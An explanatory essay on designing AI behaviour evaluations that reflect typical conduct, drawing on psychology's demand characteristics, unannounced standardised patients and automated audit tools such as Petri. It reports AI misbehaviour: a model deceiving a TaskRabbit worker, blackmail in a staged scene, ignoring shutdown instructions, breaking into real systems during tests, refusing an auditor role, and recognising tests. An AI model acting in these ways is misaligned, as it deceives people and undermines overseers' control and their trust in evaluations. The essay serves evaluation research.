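Critics object to fictional tests because the model is only playing a part. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) sets out the theory behind this objection. A language model continues text, so when a prompt introduces a character, the model writes lines that suit that character. The training text contains many stories in which an AI turns on people to save itself. If a prompt resembles the opening of such a story, the model may continue the story.

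Shanahan and colleagues illustrate their view with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks questions about it, and then asks what it was. If the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. The chatbot only kept its answers consistent and never settled on an object. They think it treats its own character the same way. In their view, its behaviour is role-play "all the way down", with no authentic voice behind the parts it plays.

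They were writing mainly about base models and say the effect of later training on this picture is unclear. Lu and colleagues' work on the Assistant Axis suggests that later training favours one character, although prompts can still move a model away from it.

Even if Shanahan and colleagues are right about every model, models still have typical behaviour. Their argument counts against the idea that a clever enough test could reveal a model's true self. But typical behaviour is an average over ordinary conversations, which a system can have without a true self. Someone who wants to know how often a chatbot flatters its users can count the cases without deciding whether it has a true self.

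Summerfield and colleagues instead criticise the method of tests for scheming, which they compare with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and her trainers were thrilled when she signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded his own chimpanzee, Nim, and analysed the signs systematically. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated demands for an orange, and Terrace found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

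In their view, researchers have prompted language models in similar ways. In a well-known story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that he would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. A researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, which the model couldn't do. In the blackmail scene from *Agentic misalignment*, the designers had closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal.

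Summerfield and colleagues suspect that some results alarm people because of the story around them. Researchers may tell a model to finish a set of problems at all costs and also to shut itself down, and the model sometimes ignores the shutdown instruction. A model told to recommend one dessert, and then told that another is better, might also waver because it was given conflicting directions, but nobody would see that as a threat to humanity. Summerfield and colleagues propose this comparison without reporting a result, so models may still treat shutdown differently from dessert recommendations.

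The comparison with apes is a strong argument against claims about what models do unprompted, but not against claims about what they can do. Nim's trainers thought he could form sentences. The discovery that they had been cueing him undermined that claim, because his signs showed no grammar of his own. Heavy prompting doesn't undermine the claim that a model can write a blackmail threat, because the model still wrote one. Summerfield and colleagues accept that such scenes show that models can behave harmfully, but rightly deny that the scenes show how often models would do so in less contrived circumstances.

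They also compare the model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly without being inclined to violence off stage. This comparison is less persuasive because a deployed model is still playing a role that its operator's prompt gives it, such as the returns assistant at Larkfield. Shanahan and colleagues themselves point out that companies use prompts and training to give chatbots friendly personas. They also warn that a role-played action has real effects once the model can send email or use a bank account, and that learning the cheat was only a character would be little comfort to a person who had lost real money.

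In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during misconfigured tests, after the prompts had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access. A model's actions can therefore have real effects even when it has been told that it is in a simulation. The incidents provide little evidence about ordinary use, because the tests had asked the models to break into a system. They also don't refute the critics, who never claimed that a model playing a part was harmless.

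The argument from assigned roles shows that giving a model a part to play doesn't by itself make a test unrepresentative. How representative the test is depends on how closely the part and the situation resemble those the model meets in use. Many shops could plausibly give a model something like the Larkfield prompt, so a set of such scenes might estimate how firmly it deals with customers. Few assistants will find in their email both a plan to replace them and proof that the person responsible is having an affair. The blackmail rate in that scene can show what a model is capable of, but it would be a poor estimate of typical behaviour even if the model fully believed the scene.

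## How can a test be built to measure typical behaviour?

To measure typical behaviour, an evaluator can measure how much the cues in the test affect the result, disguise the test, and choose conversations that resemble ordinary use. Measuring the effect of the cues doesn't remove them, and disguising the test removes only some. Neither method helps if the conversations are unlike those in ordinary use.

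### Asking subjects what they think is expected

Orne thought that no experiment could be free of demand characteristics, so *Demand characteristics and the concept of quasi-controls* (Orne, 1969) describes ways to find out what these cues convey to participants.

The simplest method is to ask subjects afterwards what they think the experiment was about. In an early study by Orne, the predicted effect appeared only in subjects who could state the hypothesis, which suggests that cues were producing it. But neither the subject nor the researcher wants to probe deeply, because a subject who admits to seeing through a deception may be disqualified, and the researcher would then need a replacement. Orne called this a "pact of ignorance". He advised starting with an open question, pressing people who say "I don't know" to guess, and having someone who hasn't seen how the subject behaved conduct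 the interview.

With a language model, the evaluator can copy the conversation after the last reply and ask the model, in the copy, what the conversation was for. A second model that isn't shown whether the first held its position can sort the answers. Orne needed new subjects for each point at which he wanted to stop and ask, because the questions made people suspicious. An evaluator can ask in a fresh copy after every turn and leave the original conversation unchanged. The answers still need careful interpretation, because the model may infer the purpose only when it is asked.

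In Orne's second method, people see the room and hear the instructions, then say how they would respond, without going through the procedure. An evaluator can similarly show a model the full script in a fresh conversation and ask which replies the script's author hoped to get. If the model's predictions match its behaviour in the test, it could have guessed what the evaluator wanted, but the match doesn't show that guessing caused the behaviour.

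In his hypnosis research, Orne also used simulators, people who didn't respond to hypnosis and whom he told to pretend that they had. An experimenter tested them alongside hypnotised subjects without knowing who was who. Orne (1971) notes in *The simulation of hypnosis* that simulators can deceive highly trained hypnotists. If both groups behave the same way, hypnosis may still have caused the hypnotised subjects' behaviour, but the experiment hasn't shown that it did.

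For models, simulators are most useful when a developer claims that new training has made a model better at resisting pressure. The older version acts as the simulator. The evaluator tells it to answer as if it had been trained to resist pressure, and graders score both versions without knowing which is which. If the older version scores as well as the new one by pretending, the test can't show that the training changed ordinary conduct. If it scores worse, the training may have had a real effect, or the older version may be bad at pretending.

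As Orne stressed, none of these methods can prove that cues caused a result. They can reveal a plausible cause, which the researcher can then vary in an experiment. Orne and his colleague Gustafson did this after a puzzling 1952 study. In that study, people who heard that a lie detector had caught them became harder to catch the next time, although police interrogators' experience suggested the opposite. Interviews revealed that many students wanted the machine to catch them because they believed only habitual liars could fool it.

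Gustafson and Orne gave one group of students that belief and told another group that highly intelligent, mature people could fool the machine. The second group therefore had a motive to escape detection, as real suspects do. In that group, students who were told that the machine had caught them reacted more strongly to their next lie than those who thought they had fooled it, which matched the interrogators' experience. Gustafson and Orne did not tell either group to react differently. Orne thought that showing that subjects do what they are told would prove little.

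### Pushing the demand in both directions

In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) develop a general method that uses deliberate cues. They tell some participants that they expect them to do more of something than they normally would, and tell others that they expect them to do less. If these statements are stronger than any hidden cue in the experiment, how people would behave without cues lies between the two results.

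The method assumes that people, on average, don't do the opposite of what the researchers want. It also assumes that the statement is at least as informative as the hidden cue. De Quidt and colleagues model a participant's belief about what the researchers want as

belief = (L + T) / (1 + L · T),

where L is the hidden cue and T is the added statement. Both run from −1 (the researchers want less) to 1 (they want more). If L is 0.4 and T is −0.6, the belief is −0.2 / 0.76 ≈ −0.26. The participant now thinks the researchers want less, so his behaviour gives a valid lower limit. If T is only −0.3, the belief is 0.1 / 0.88 ≈ 0.11. He still thinks they want more, and the supposed lower limit is too high.

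About 19,000 people took part in online experiments covering 11 tasks, such as sharing money, investing it and pressing keys for ten minutes. When the researchers only said whether they expected participants to do more or less, responses to the two versions differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations. When they said that participants would "do us a favor" by doing more or less, the gap averaged 0.6 standard deviations and ranged from 0.23 to 1.06 across tasks. In a follow-up, people chose once without a request and once with one. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% didn't change and 5% moved in the opposite direction.

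The same method can test whether a comparison is robust. To find the lowest possible effect of paying people for effort, researchers can compare paid participants who were asked for less effort with unpaid participants who were asked for more. With the stronger wording of these requests, pay raised effort by between 0.23 and 1.21 standard deviations, so the effect was positive even in the least favourable comparison.

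### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose an evaluator tests a model with three wordings, running 200 conversations for each, and in every conversation a user who is wrong pressures the model. The intervals below use Wilson's method, a standard method for percentages.

| Wording | Conversations in which the model holds | Firmness | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to be accommodating | 70 of 200 | 35% | 29% to 42% |
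| Neutral | 124 of 200 | 62% | 55% to 68% |
| Told to be firm | 182 of 200 | 91% | 86% to 94% |

The range is 35% to 91%, or about 29% to 94% with sampling error. If both assumptions hold, it contains the firmness the model would show in these conversations without any hint of what the evaluator wanted. The neutral score may be close to that figure, but the range alone can't confirm this, because the neutral prompt may also contain a hint.

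A range of 56 points is too wide to be very useful as an estimate. "Be firm" is also an order, so the figures at the ends of the range partly measure obedience. Prompts closer to the weaker statements would tell the model that the evaluators expect it to keep its answers more often, or less often, than usual. If those prompts gave 67% and 58%, hints of that strength would have little effect, and the evaluator could report the narrow range beside the wide one.

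The rate in ordinary use could fall outside even the wide range, because the method changes only the instruction and keeps the same 200 conversations. If those conversations are much harder than most real disputes, the model might hold its position with 95% of real users. The rate might instead be 25% if real users keep arguing over thirty messages and the model gives in.

The assumption that the model moves in the requested direction can also fail. Instructions against sycophancy, for example, made some models give way sooner. A neutral score outside the other two would suggest such a failure. Here the neutral score falls between them, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that the assumptions hold.

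### Doctors and unannounced patients

Medical researchers can directly compare doctors' behaviour in a test with their ordinary conduct. For *Does competence of general practitioners predict their performance?*, Rethans, Sturmans and colleagues (1991) trained people to play patients with a tension headache, acute diarrhoea, shoulder pain or diabetes. These "standardised patients" presented the same complaint to each doctor and afterwards used a checklist based on national guidelines to record what the doctor had done.

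The researchers wrote to all 442 general practitioners in the Dutch province of Limburg, and 137 agreed to receive such patients at some point over three years. The doctors didn't know when the visits would happen or what the complaints would be. At least a year later, the actors began visiting 39 of them during normal surgery hours. The researchers had asked the doctors to report anyone they suspected, but the doctors detected none of the actors in 156 visits.

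Five months after the visits, 34 of the doctors came to the medical school for an announced test. They saw the same four cases, played by different people. They were told to do their best and had no time pressure. The table gives averages over the four cases combined and the correlation between the doctors' results in the two settings.

| | Unannounced, in practice | Announced test | Correlation |
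|---|---|---|---|
| Actions the guidelines require (maximum 68) | 37.1 | 49.1 | 0.00 |
| Superfluous actions | 9.1 | 20.3 | 0.05 |
| All actions | 54.7 | 81.8 | −0.04 |
| Consultation time in minutes | 38.7 | 55.6 | 0.49 |

The doctors took 49% more actions in the test than in practice. These included more of what the guidelines required, so many of their omissions in practice weren't due to ignorance. But superfluous actions more than doubled, and required actions fell from about 68% of the total in practice to 60% in the test.

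The test also failed to identify the doctors who did most in practice. With only 34 doctors, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −0.04 runs from about −0.37 to 0.30, so a modest relation is possible but a strong one is unlikely. Rethans and colleagues found a correlation of 0.45 when they divided each doctor's efficiency by the time taken, and concluded that a test can predict practice if it accounts for both efficiency and time. But efficiency alone correlated only 0.08 between the settings, so the 0.45 may be mostly because slow doctors were slow in both settings.

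Rethans and colleagues caution that four cases per doctor are too few to generalise from, and that the 31% who volunteered may not have been typical. The test condition also combined the announcement, the instruction to do one's best and the removal of time pressure, so the study can't show which of them mattered. Diabetes was an exception to several of the patterns. The doctors explained that they normally gather information about a chronic disease over several appointments, so a single visit gave a poor picture of that care.

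An evaluator can copy the design by giving a model the same disputes twice, changing the names and details the second time. She sends one version through the ordinary product, with its usual system prompt, and begins the other by announcing that it is a test. Unlike Rethans and colleagues, she can separately add an instruction telling the model to do its best and measure the effect of that instruction.

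### Realism checks in automated audits

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, automates the standardised-patient method for language models. One model, the auditor, plays the user and makes up the files and tool results that the model under test receives. Other models then grade the transcript.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a realism classifier, a model that checks each of the auditor's moves and sends implausible ones back for rewriting before the tested model sees them. The researchers also rewrote the scenario instructions. In Claude models, the classifier alone reduced signs of evaluation awareness by a median of 37.2%, the new instructions alone by 21.7%, and both together by 47.3%.

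About half of the signs therefore remained, and some cues can't be removed without changing what the test measures. Anthropic distinguishes cues that belong to the task, such as access to sensitive information, from careless staging, such as tools that return inconsistent results. When the researchers made scenarios more realistic by burying an opportunity for misconduct among mundane details, some models didn't notice it, so a low rate of misconduct could mean only that the models had missed the opportunity. This should be less of a problem in tests of pushback, because the user states the mistaken claim outright.

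In May 2026, Anthropic handed development of Petri to the nonprofit Meridian Labs (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). The handover coincided with the release of Petri 3.0. Anthropic says an add-on called Dish can run tests with a model's real system prompt and the software the model runs in when deployed. The evaluator then doesn't have to invent the product, but another model still plays the user.

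Researchers measure how realistic a test is with a realism win rate, which is how often a judging model picks an audit transcript over a real one as the more realistic. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge can't tell them apart. Two methods have raised the rate, but both results are well short of 50%. In tests of whether coding models cheat on their tasks, Anthropic raised it from 4.6% to 32.8% by giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reports that criticising and revising the auditor's messages before sending them raised the rate from 10% to 26% and reduced remarks about testing, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the tested model.

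A test can also start from a real session and let the auditor continue it. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) compares the win rate of each continuation with that of the session it came from. Some real sessions are already odd, so this comparison is needed to show whether the audit made them less realistic. An evaluator could test firmness similarly, by taking a real conversation up to the user's first objection and having a simulated user continue the argument.

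A win rate measures what the judge noticed, and the tested model may notice something else. Counting a model's remarks about testing can also miss cases where it recognises the test without saying so. In another set of audits, Anthropic chose its main case studies from runs in which the model hadn't said it was in an evaluation, but warned that this was far from enough to settle whether the model had recognised one.

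### Would a capable model recognise any test?

Disguising tests may eventually stop working if models keep getting better at recognising them. When testers challenged Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a political topic, it said they might be "checking whether I push back consistently" (Fortune, 2025). Similar remarks appeared in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenarios were strange. This is a serious problem for tests of firmness, because the model named the behaviour they score.

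The Dutch doctors, however, knew that some of their patients would be actors. They presumably treated the actors like other patients because they couldn't tell them apart. Similarly, if a model suspects tests and real conversations equally often, its suspicion doesn't distort the comparison between them. Even a very capable model can't tell tests from real conversations if the two don't differ. Replaying a real conversation comes close to this for a single reply, but a simulated user may reveal the test as soon as it takes over.

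Realistic writing isn't enough if the situation itself is rare. Among all the conversations in which a model meets a certain situation,

share that are tests = number of tests / (number of tests + number of real cases).

Suppose a model has 100 million real conversations and evaluators run 1,000 perfectly realistic tests of one situation. If that situation also arises in one in a thousand real conversations, there are 100,000 real cases, and tests make up only about 1% of the total. But if it arises in just one real conversation, tests make up 99.9%, and a model given these figures could correctly infer that it was probably being tested, however realistic the test.

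The objection is therefore strong against staged scenes of blackmail or sabotage, but much weaker against tests of how a model responds to everyday pushback. Users often dispute chatbots' answers, so an evaluator can find plenty of real examples to copy or replay. A developer can also measure the behaviour in live conversations after release, when there is no test to recognise.

### Choosing the conversations

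Even a perfectly disguised test can give the wrong average if it covers too few situations. The 200 conversations in the worked example might be 20 disputes run ten times each. Runs of the same dispute tend to turn out alike, so they provide less information than 200 different disputes. Bose likewise cautions that his 41,904 trials aren't independent samples. A standard correction is

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ),

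where n is the number of conversations, m is the number of runs per dispute, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same dispute. If ρ is 0.3, the 200 conversations are worth about 54 independent ones, and the interval around 62% widens from 55%–68% to 49%–74%. Running 100 disputes twice each would cost the same but be worth 154 independent conversations, with an interval of 54% to 69%.

The conversations also need realistic lengths. Suppose that 70% of users would object once before giving up, 20% twice and 10% five times, and that the model holds its position through those numbers of objections in 90%, 80% and 50% of cases. Its firmness with this mix of users is

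0.70 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 84%.

A test in which every user objects five times would give a result of 50%. When estimating the mix from real conversations, simply counting objections makes users look less persistent than they are, because people stop objecting once the model gives in.

To estimate typical behaviour, an evaluator should use the product's system prompt and add nothing about firmness, candour or evaluation. Gao and Kreiss call for tests that don't look like tests to a model. An evaluator can check her wording by running some conversations both with and without the name of the behaviour she is testing, as Bose did.

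### What to report

Evaluators should report the uninstructed result and each instructed result separately, because an average of them doesn't describe any situation a user would meet. Bose planned to summarise each experiment in a single score, but dropped the score because it hid the most important differences. He instead reported each condition separately and counted refusals as a separate outcome.

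*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that the outcome of an automated audit can also depend on the background material the auditor receives. Some of the paper's planned comparisons were missing because GPT-5.6 refused to act as the auditor.

A report of a firmness test should include:

- the exact model version, system prompt and tools
- what counts as holding a position, with refusal and pushback scored separately
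- where the situations came from, and how common each is in ordinary use
- the number of situations, runs per situation and objections per conversation
- firmness without any added instruction, with a confidence interval
- firmness under each instruction, in both directions, with the exact wording
- results from calm versions and from conversations in which the user was right
- who or what played the user and graded the replies, and how often human readers agreed with the grades
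- how often the model mentioned a test, both in the test and in real conversations
- refusals, unreadable replies and abandoned runs, by either the tested model or the auditor
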